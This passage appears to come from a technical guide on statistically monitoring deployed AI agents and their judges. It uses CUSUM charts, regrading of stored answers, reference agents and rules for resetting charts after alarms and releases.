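A new model version or grading prompt can change a judge's standards. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation. The average of 50 independent items varies about a seventh as much as a single item, so the same shift would be about 2.3 sigma on a chart of nightly 50-item averages. A judge that became stricter by that amount would trigger an alarm in three or four nights on average.

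Mistral-Small 3.2 failed differently, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though its written comments remained specific to each proposal. A chart of these scores would look stable because changes in quality would hardly affect them.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If every score shifts by a similar amount, recalibration is enough. If the judge ranks the items in a different order, the team has to rescore them. If most scores bunch at one value, the team should not use the new judge for that task.

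A fixed judge can also become less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that the judge's agreement with people can decline simply because the cases it scores change. This mainly affects teams that score live traffic, but new kinds of answers to a fixed test could have the same effect.

### Human raters in a deployed agent

Human judges differ as well. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, working paper, October 2026) studied an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches on a nine-category checklist. One reviewer worked on every batch. A second joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on.

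The second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below the first reviewer's on the same batches. The difference was 1.40 standard deviations for latency but only 0.13 for conversation structure, so no single correction could remove it. The stricter reviewer also reported fewer critical failures. An interview's batch explained only 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%.

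The unadjusted scores showed almost no trend over the five months. When Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, they found a rise of 0.53 standard deviations over the same period. The scores given by the reviewer who worked throughout also rose, which supports the adjustment. However, the data would look the same if both reviewers had gradually become more lenient.

The firm released new production versions three times, but the agent's scores also moved between releases. Most of this movement was a single jump of 0.34 standard deviations between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the previous release. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for this jump and the releases, the scores were consistent with a constant level.

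The jump came just as the second reviewer started, so the adjustment could have caused part of it. The gap between the reviewers was only 0.53 standard deviations in the 1 June batch, so subtracting the average gap overcorrected. A rough calculation suggests that the overcorrection explains less than 0.1 of the jump. The rest could come from an unlogged change, an update by the model's vendor or a different mix of candidates. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May.

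Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without evaluation, the firm's uncertainty about the agent's level would be as large as the biggest change they observed at a release. The 95% interval is 1 to 21 weeks, and the calculation assumes steady movement, although most of the movement came in one jump. The estimate is therefore weak evidence for any particular testing interval, but it does show that testing only after releases can miss changes.

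### Judge agreement and false alarms without a change

In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (November 2026), Ren and Ahn tested whether model judges are more consistent when they answer narrow questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently graded 259 answers from SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that Ren and Ahn's team operates. In one method, the judges answered yes-or-no questions and fixed rules turned the results into a score. In the other, they gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

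Differences between the answers accounted for 86% of the variance in scores from the yes-or-no questions and 81% of the variance in the overall scores. Disagreement between the judges accounted for the rest. When the judges classified how well whole sessions had gone, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81 with the rules and 0.63 without them. Both judges come from the same company and may share errors, and Ren and Ahn acknowledge that agreement does not prove correctness.

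Narrow questions are not always reliable. Opus flagged 53 cases of overclaiming and Sonnet only 15, so replacing Opus with Sonnet would have made the problem appear to shrink by 72%. The amount of text the judges see also affects the scores. To save money, the first version of the evaluation showed them only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. When they received the full text of the same 20 reports, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79. On a chart, this would look as if the agent had declined by 13 points.

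Ren and Ahn also measured false alarms directly by randomly splitting the agent's 1,136 users into two halves 4,000 times and comparing the halves on seven measures, including failure rate and latency. Both halves used the same agent, so every significant difference was a false alarm. A test that treated each turn of a conversation as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of splits. If the turns and the seven measures had been independent, the figure would have been about 28%.

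Much of the excess in false alarms arose because turns from the same user resemble one another. After Ren and Ahn grouped the turns by user and recalibrated the limits, the false-alarm rate fell to 4.5% on splits they had not used for calibration. The stricter test was less sensitive, and the failure rate had to rise from 3.6% to 6.8% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Each split compared users over the same period, so the experiment did not test the effect of correlation between nights.

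### Changed tasks, broken tools and missing results

Editing the test changes the score even if the grading stays the same. If a team replaces five tasks that the agent always passes with five that it passes half the time, the expected score falls by 5 points. The old target no longer applies, so the chart needs a restart.

Equipment around the agent can fail too. In Zhang and Esposito's study, a candidate who reconnected during an interview could start a second recording that overwrote the first, and reviewers may have blamed the agent for the resulting faults. A broken tool is harder to classify. If it fails only in the test environment, the drop in scores is misleading, but if customers depend on the same tool, they are getting worse results too.

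The team needs to set a rule for timeouts in advance. If the provider's servers stall and four of the 50 tasks never finish, counting them as failures lowers the expected score from 0.80 to about 0.74. Excluding every timeout can inflate the score instead. If the agent gets stuck in loops on five of the ten tasks it would have failed anyway, excluding those five raises its score from 0.80 to 0.89. A sensible rule is to rerun tasks that failed because of the test equipment or a confirmed provider outage, and to count a task as failed if the agent used up its time.

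Refusing a legitimate task usually counts as a failure, because the user gets no answer. But a sudden rise in refusals often has a different cause from a rise in wrong answers, so the team should record the two separately. It should also chart the share of missing results, since an increase in that share may be the first sign of a problem.

If a whole session is missing, the simplest approach is to leave the total unchanged until the next one. Mathieu and colleagues suggest carrying the total across short gaps and returning it to zero after long ones. They also allow a restart at every missing value, but a nightly test that missed one night a week would then never get the ten or so uninterrupted nights it usually needs to detect a 5.7-point fall.

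### Checks that separate the causes

The quickest check after an alarm is to have the current judge regrade stored answers from the baseline period. These answers haven't changed, so a systematic change in their grades must come from the grading. Suppose the judge regrades 200 answers, failing 12 that it used to pass and passing two that it used to fail. The pass rate falls by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9. Having the current judge grade the same answers twice shows how much of the difference is ordinary inconsistency.

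If the grades hold steady, a general change in the judge is unlikely. The judge may still treat new kinds of answers differently, and the tasks or tools may have changed. A team that still has the old judge can also use it to grade recent answers. If the old judge gives them lower grades too, the new judge did not cause the drop in score.

#### Anchor tasks

Anchor tasks are tasks that stay the same when the team revises the rest of the test. If the overall score drops after a revision but the score on the anchor tasks does not, the revision is the likely cause. This comparison needs several nights of scores because, with 20 anchor tasks, the score for one night has a standard deviation of about 9 points, while the average over ten nights has one of about 3. A steady anchor score does not rule out a decline on kinds of work the anchor tasks do not include, and a broken tool or stricter judge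 affects the anchor score too.

#### A second chart on the judge

To monitor the judge continuously, a team can store a set of human-graded answers and have the current judge regrade some of them every night. A second chart tracks the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones. *Who Drifted* tests this idea in simulations with real grades for chatbot answers and summaries. With 200 stored answers and one regrading after every five new items, the method detected a real change to a more lenient judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 stored answers and one regrading after every 20 new items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each type of task.

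Too little regrading can also lead the team to blame the agent. In a simulated change to a harsher judge, the smaller set revealed the change so slowly that the main monitor usually raised its alarm first. As a result, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the system on chatbot answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

A Page–Hinkley test with calibrated thresholds detected the lenient change in only 8% of runs on chatbot answers and 40% on summaries, while a betting detector caught it in 97% and 83%. A nightly test can compensate for a less sensitive detector by regrading more answers. Suppose the judge regrades 40 answers a night and disagrees with its earlier verdict on 6% of them by chance. A CUSUM chart of the gap would detect a 5-point change in strictness after four or five nights on average, compared with about 13 for the main chart.

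A change in the judge does not rule out a regression in the agent, since both can happen at once. When both happen, the rule in *Who Drifted* attributes the drift to the judge by design, so the team has to correct the grading and then check the agent's scores again.

The stored answers also have to resemble current work. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed set, but by only 0.11 on the wider pool, where the difference could have been chance. Having people regularly grade new answers helps. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that had people regrade about 300 recent items every week, with extra weight on newer material. The judge stayed within the range of the human raters throughout a large online trial. New samples can reveal problems that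 a fixed set misses, but they also allow the human standard to shift.

#### A frozen reference agent

A team can also run an old, unchanged agent on the same tasks every night and chart the difference between its score and the current agent's. A stricter judge, harder tasks or a failed search service should lower both scores and leave the difference roughly the same. If only the current agent's score falls, the cause is probably a change in that agent.

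The reference agent has to be frozen, with a fixed prompt and a model the team hosts, because a provider can change a model it hosts. Even then, the judge could treat the two agents' styles differently, or a tool update could break only one of them. The comparison also adds noise. If the two scores vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of 8.0 points instead of 5.7, and a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 19 nights instead of ten to detect a 5.7-point fall. It is therefore better to keep the ordinary chart for alarms and use the difference to investigate them.

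Mathieu and colleagues make a similar comparison with sunspot counts. They divide each observatory's count by the median across observatories, which removes changes in the sun itself. A company with many agents could subtract the night's median score from each agent's score, but this would hide a fault that affected most of the agents.

### Declines that produce no alarm

A team that checks the judge only after an alarm can miss a decline. If the agent's true pass rate falls by 5.7 points while a new judge is 6 points more lenient than the old one, the recorded score rises slightly and the chart raises no alarm. Regrading stored answers on a schedule and after every known change to the judge would reveal the difference in leniency.

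Averages over task types can hide a decline even when the grading is sound. Suppose the 50 tasks are split evenly among five types, and the pass rate on one type falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The overall score falls by 6 points, which takes about nine nights to detect on average. A separate chart for that type would take four or five nights, even with thresholds raised to keep the combined false-alarm rate the same. In *Who Drifted*, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a monitor with separate topics did. Separate charts are slower to detect a small decline that affects every type equally, so the team should keep the overall chart as well.

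After the April release, the interviewing agent's average checklist score rose by 0.20 standard deviations while its rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. Later, on a test version that candidates never used, reviewers' overall impression scores fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist scores barely moved. Separate charts for each checklist category would also have missed most of that decline, because the checklist did not measure whatever the reviewers had noticed.

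## Resetting the chart after alarms and updates

Resetting a chart after an alarm can mean three different actions. A team can clear the total, which returns it to zero or another starting value. It can change the target, which is the level the chart compares new scores with. Or it can close the alarm, which records that nobody needs to investigate further. A tool that does all three can erase the evidence of a decline that nobody has fixed. Restarting a Page–Hinkley test, for example, discards both the total and the target, because its target is the average score since the last start.

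The habit of clearing the total comes from factories. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, trace it to Page's original setting, in which "the production may be suspended and a machine reset". The old total no longer describes a repaired machine, but it may still describe an agent, which usually keeps working while the team investigates.

| Case | Total | Target | Alarm record |
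|---|---|---|---|
| Cause found and repaired | Restart at h/2 | Keep | Close once new scores confirm the repair |
| Cause unknown | Keep | Keep | Leave open |
| False alarm | Clear to zero | Keep | Close and label as false |
| New level accepted | Clear to zero | Change | Close with the reason and the name of whoever decided |
| Test changed | Clear to zero | Change | Leave any earlier alarm open |

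If the team withdraws a bad instruction, the earlier low scores should not count against the repaired agent, because they came from a version that no longer runs. The target stays at 0.80 because the repair should restore that level.

If the team finds no cause, it should not reset the total, because failing to find a cause is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, Anthropic's internal testing showed no regression from the instruction that the company later withdrew. After about ten more nights, the total will usually be close to zero if the agent is unchanged and far above the threshold if it has declined by one sigma.

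A team should call an alarm false only if it has positive evidence, such as ten new sessions with a normal average. That average has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a result near 0.80 is strong evidence against a 5.7-point fall but weak evidence against a 3-point one. The sessions must be new because the scores just before an alarm tend to be low by chance. The team should also count its false alarms. With an ARL0 of 938 nights, an unchanged agent has less than a 1% chance of producing three false alarms in a year, so a team that sees three should check its sigma and look for correlated sessions.

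A company might deliberately accept a lower score, such as a pass rate of 0.77, to switch to a cheaper model. The chart then needs a new target, which should come from a new baseline period. The sessions that led to the alarm are a poor baseline because their average is probably too low.

A changed test also needs a new target, but an open alarm stays open because changing the test does not repair the agent. The team can run both versions of the test on the same agent for several nights and adjust the old target by the average difference between the scores. After 20 nights, that average has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the two scores vary independently.

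The team should store every raw score. If it learns in June that the judge changed in April, it can then correct the target from the date of the change and recalculate the total.

### Clearing the total while the decline continues

If someone clears the total after an alarm without fixing the cause, the total has to build up again before the chart raises another alarm. For a nightly agent whose score has fallen by one sigma, this takes about ten more sessions on average. In the earlier example of an agent with 1,000 jobs a day, nearly 600 extra failures occur during that time while no alarm is open. If the team clears the total after every alarm, a single unrepaired decline produces about 35 alarms a year, and each one looks like a new, short incident.

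A short interval between alarms can reveal this mistake. After the team clears the total, an unchanged agent has only about a 2% chance of triggering an alarm within three weeks. If a second alarm comes that soon, the first was probably real, and the team should treat both as signs of the same decline.

Automatic resets can have the same effect. In Menelaus' *Change Detection Examples*, a tutorial for the drift-detection library, a CUSUM detector reset itself after each alarm. It raised several alarms during one artificial drift and another, apparently false, after the drift ended. The tutorial suggests that the threshold may have been too sensitive for the new data. The detector also needed 50 observations after each reset before it could raise another alarm, so an agent with one session a night would go unmonitored for seven weeks.

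Restarting the chart on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has raised an alarm, can hide declines. Suppose a script resets the total to zero every week. After a one-sigma fall, the total gains an average of about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 sigma per night, or 3.5 sigma in a week, which is short of the threshold of 5. Noise still carries it over the threshold in about one week out of three. If the fall begins at a restart, the average delay before an alarm is about 19 nights, compared with ten without the weekly restarts.

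Weekly restarts delay the detection of smaller declines even more. After a half-sigma fall, the total has no upward trend and the chance of an alarm in any one week is about 5%, so the average delay grows from 38 nights to roughly 140. Weekly restarts also reduce false alarms, so a lower threshold would remove some of the added delay, but the chart would still discard evidence from earlier weeks.

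### A head start after a repair

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends making the chart more sensitive just after a restart, in case the repair did not work. The usual method is a head start, which James Lucas and R. B. Crosier proposed in 1982. The total restarts at h/2 instead of zero. For the nightly agent, h/2 is 2.5 sigma, or about seven tasks.

The table shows average run lengths for two-sided charts with k = 0.5. The figures for h = 5 come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, and those for h = 4 come from Lucas and Crosier, as listed in R Documentation.

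| Fall in sigma | h = 5, start at 0 | h = 5, start at h/2 | h = 4, start at 0 | h = 4, start at h/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 465 | 430 | 168 | 149 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

With h = 5, the head start cuts the delay after a one-sigma fall by 39% but reduces ARL0 by only 7.5%. The reduction in ARL0 is small because an unchanged agent's total takes only about five or six nights to fall from 2.5 sigma to zero, and from then on the chart behaves as if it had started at zero.

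Starting halfway also tests the repair, by showing whether the total reaches zero or the threshold first. By the same kind of approximation as Siegmund's, the total has about a 4% chance of reaching the threshold first if the agent is fully repaired, and about a 4% chance of reaching zero first if a one-sigma fall remains unrepaired. In both cases the test takes about six nights on average. The team can therefore close the alarm when the total reaches zero. If the repair removed only half of a one-sigma fall, the two outcomes are equally likely, so a return to zero does not prove that the repair was complete.

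The published delays apply only if the decline is already present at the restart. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL* warns that if the shift comes later, the ordinary run lengths are a better guide, because the head start has usually disappeared by then. A team that restarted the chart 12 times a year with a head start each time would also get about one extra false alarm every two years. A head start makes sense after a repair, when there is a specific reason to doubt the agent, but not after a false alarm.

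The best settings for a chart designed around a head start are slightly different. For a two-sided chart with an ARL0 of 370 and a one-sigma shift present at the start, SigmaXL's calculator gives k = 0.41 and h = 5.7 as the best choice, with an average delay of 6.1 sessions. The gain is too small to justify changing k at every restart.

### Charts that keep accumulating

A team that cannot stop or repair the agent immediately can keep the chart running without resetting it after an alarm. Gandy and Lau designed such a chart for monitoring hospitals, which rarely close because of a suspected fall in quality. The alarm stays on while the total is above the threshold and stops when the total drops below it. The chart therefore marks a period of poor performance instead of a series of separate alarms.

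An ordinary total can climb so high during a long decline that it takes weeks to come down after the agent has recovered. Gandy and Lau prevent this with a ceiling. For a downward chart of agent scores, their rule becomes

Sₜ = min(C, max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (target − xₜ) − K)),

where C is the ceiling. They set it at twice the threshold in their example, which has the same k and h as the nightly chart and a one-sigma change from time 20 to time 60. Gandy and Lau compared three versions on one simulated record.

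| Version | When it signalled |
|---|---|
| Keeps running, with a ceiling at 10 | From 33 to 66 |
| Keeps running, without a ceiling | From 33 to 86 |
| Returns to zero after each alarm | At 33, 37, 49 and 56 |

The chart with the ceiling stopped signalling six steps after recovery, compared with 26 for the chart without one. The restarting chart gave four alarms and no indication that the problem had ended. One record isn't enough to establish typical delays, but arithmetic supports the pattern. During 40 sessions of a one-sigma decline, an uncapped total rises to about 20, then takes about 30 sessions to fall back to 5 at a rate of 0.5 per session. A total capped at 10 takes about 10 sessions.

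With the ceiling at twice the threshold, the chart responds to recovery the same way it responds to decline. While a one-sigma fall persists, the capped total drops below the threshold by chance about once in 930 sessions, the same rate at which an unchanged agent's total rises above it. A lower ceiling would end the alarm sooner after a real recovery, but it would also end the alarm more often while the agent was still failing.

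Gandy and Lau also wanted to monitor many hospitals at once, much as a company might monitor many agents. They convert each total into a p-value, the chance that a chart would be at least that high at that time if performance had not changed. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which, for N agents and a limit of 5%, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/N, and flags that agent and all those ranked before it.

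This limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged agents that are false alarms. The rate stayed below 5% in 10,000 simulations with 100 streams each. But a flag counted as false only if the stream had been unchanged since its total was last zero. Flagging an agent that had recovered but whose total was still high did not count as a false alarm, so the share of flagged agents that are healthy can exceed 5%.

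### New releases and a long-term target

Updates cause a more serious problem than alarms because each one gives the team a legitimate reason to set a new target. Suppose the nightly agent gets a new version every 30 days, and each version's pass rate is one percentage point lower than the last. If the team estimates a new target for every version, the expected shortfall from the target is always zero. After 12 releases the pass rate has dropped from 0.80 to 0.68, and any alarm in that year would have been false. A rolling target hides a decline in the same way, but here the team approves each new target.

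Comparing each version with its predecessor before release does not prevent this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 400 sessions of each version.

Researchers who study updates to medical software call the cumulative loss bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated policies a regulator could use to approve successive updates automatically. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not limit the rate of wrong approvals. Two policies with such limits controlled it without greatly reducing the number of useful updates that passed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that errors accumulate across separate tests, and that the existing remedies assume the data's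 distribution stays the same. An agent whose users and tools change does not meet that assumption, so a team can't rely on approval tests alone.

A team can keep two charts. The release chart compares scores with the current version's level and restarts with each release. It detects changes that happen between releases, such as an unannounced change by the model's provider. The long-term chart compares every version with one fixed target and keeps its total across releases. In the example, the long-term total starts to rise after the third release, when the loss first exceeds K. Without noise, it passes the threshold 20 nights after the fourth release, when the agent has lost four points.

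Raising h from 5 to about 5.7 on both charts keeps their combined ARL0 at 938 nights or more and delays detection of a one-sigma fall by less than two nights. Frequent releases leave the release chart little time to run. If a baseline takes 20 nights and a version lasts 30, the chart runs for only ten. The long-term chart needs no new baseline, so it keeps monitoring during the other 20.

The long-term target can allow for some loss. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose testing whether a clinical model's performance has dropped from its pre-deployment level by more than a set tolerance. Users choose the tolerance based on how large a drop would matter in practice. The paper covers models that predict diagnoses and risks, not language models, but the idea suits an agent too.

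The team can build a tolerance into a CUSUM chart by setting K halfway between the loss it will tolerate and the loss it wants to detect. This is the earlier midpoint rule with a lower starting level. If the team tolerates a loss of two points in the nightly agent's score and wants to detect a loss of six, K is four points. With a threshold of about 37 points, an agent that has lost exactly two points triggers an alarm about once in 938 nights. The average delay is about 60 nights for a loss of four points and 18 for a loss of six. Losses accepted over several releases all count toward the same two-point tolerance.

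The team should raise the long-term target after a lasting improvement. It should lower the target only through a deliberate, recorded decision, separate from approving any one release.

### Dating the start of a decline

To find the cause of an alarm, the team needs to know when the decline began. The usual estimate is the first session after the total was last zero, which was session 6 in the invented fourteen-night record. It is easy to read from the chart but often wrong.

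The last zero can put the start of a decline too early. An unchanged agent's total is at zero on only about 53% of nights, so chance may already have lifted it when the decline begins, and the last zero may be well before that. The estimate can also be too late, because a few good scores can bring the total back to zero after the decline has started. If the total is at zero when a one-sigma fall begins, it has about a 47% chance of returning to zero after the fall starts. The estimate is therefore exactly right only about 28% of the time (0.53 × 0.53), and early and late errors are about equally common.

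A standard approximation for the estimated date of a sudden change gives the size of these errors. After a one-sigma fall, the estimate is within about eight sessions of the true date 90% of the time. The margin is inversely proportional to the square of the fall, so it grows to about 27 sessions for a 3-point fall on a chart designed for it. These margins don't apply to a slow decline, where the total may not leave zero until well after the decline has begun.

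For the nightly agent, the team should therefore list every change from about eight sessions before the estimated start up to the alarm. If the team releases a version every week, that period contains at least two releases on average, and the team cannot identify the faulty one from the date alone. Running the older versions on the same tasks is a better way to find it.

Formal methods give a confidence set, a range of dates that contains the true start of the decline with a stated probability. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) notes that statisticians had largely overlooked this problem. Ding (2003) and Wu (2007) gave methods for CUSUM charts, but these require exact knowledge of the distributions before and after the change, and their stated coverage holds only in the limit, when the change comes very late and false alarms are very rare. The 2025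 paper's method is more general and doesn't require exact knowledge of the distributions. The paper also cites a correction for the estimated level after the change, which otherwise tends to exaggerate the decline.

*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) presents a method that requires only that the score distributions before and after the change differ. The method suits lopsided pass counts, but an alarm after only ten noisy sessions will usually still leave several possible starting dates for the change.

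### A new reference without clearing the alarm evidence

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) describes an experiment that kept the reference separate from the alarm evidence. It considers a deployed model whose inputs are free to see but whose answers cost money to check. The monitor compares each block of inputs with a stored reference and, if a block looks unusual, checks every answer in the next block. An alarm depends only on the checked answers, which feed a betting detector that tests whether the error rate exceeds a fixed limit.

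Cao used a model that predicts people's income from American census survey data. The model was trained on Californian records, where its error rate was 17.1%, and the limit was set at 20.1%. On data from Washington, DC, the inputs looked different but the error rate fell to 14.9%. Although the shift was harmless, the monitor kept checking about 99.8% of all answers, compared with a budget of 1% or less on Californian data.

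A modified monitor could update its reference for the inputs once it had collected at least 2,700 checked answers and a test showed that the error rate was below the limit. It estimated the new reference from recent data and left the betting detector's wealth unchanged. The share of answers checked fell to about 2% over the whole period after the shift and to between 0.15% and 0.70% at the end, depending on the budget. None of the 500 simulated runs at each of three budgets raised a false alarm. The modified monitor detected harmful shifts to other states as quickly as the original.

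Cao compared the modified monitor with one that never updated its reference, so the experiment shows that updating saves labels, but not how much keeping the alarm evidence helped. Cao tested the modification on one task with one harmless shift and allowed at most three updates per run.

The evidence could stay because the limit on the error rate did not change. Similarly, if an agent's customers start asking different questions but the required pass rate stays at 0.80, the agent's team can update its description of normal questions and keep the total. If the team changes the required pass rate, the old total measures shortfalls from a level that no longer applies, so the team should clear it or recalculate it from the stored scores.

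### From alarm to restart

The following procedure combines these rules for a nightly test with a release chart and a long-term chart.

1. After each session, store the raw score and the versions of the agent, test and judge. Update both totals, with a floor at zero and a ceiling at twice the threshold.
2. If either total passes its threshold, open an alarm. Record the date, both totals and the session after the total was last zero. Do not clear anything.
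3. Check the judge, the tasks and the tools. Then list every change to the agent from about eight sessions before the estimated start, and run older versions on the same tasks if several changes are possible causes.
4. Act on the result:
   - If the team has repaired the cause, restart both totals at half their thresholds and keep both targets. Close the alarm when the totals reach zero. If either passes its threshold first, treat the repair as failed.
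   - If the cause is unknown, keep both totals and leave the alarm open. Once the totals have returned to zero without a repair, close it as unexplained.
   - If new sessions show that the alarm was false, clear both totals, keep both targets and count the false alarm.
   - If the team accepts a lower level, clear the release chart and give it a new target. Keep the long-term chart as it is unless someone with the authority to do so lowers its target.
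   - If the test or judge has changed, correct both targets from the date of the change and recalculate both totals from the stored scores.
5. At each release, start a new release chart and leave the long-term chart running. Any open alarm stays open until new scores show that the release fixed the problem.
6. If an alarm comes within three weeks of a cleared total, reopen the previous investigation.
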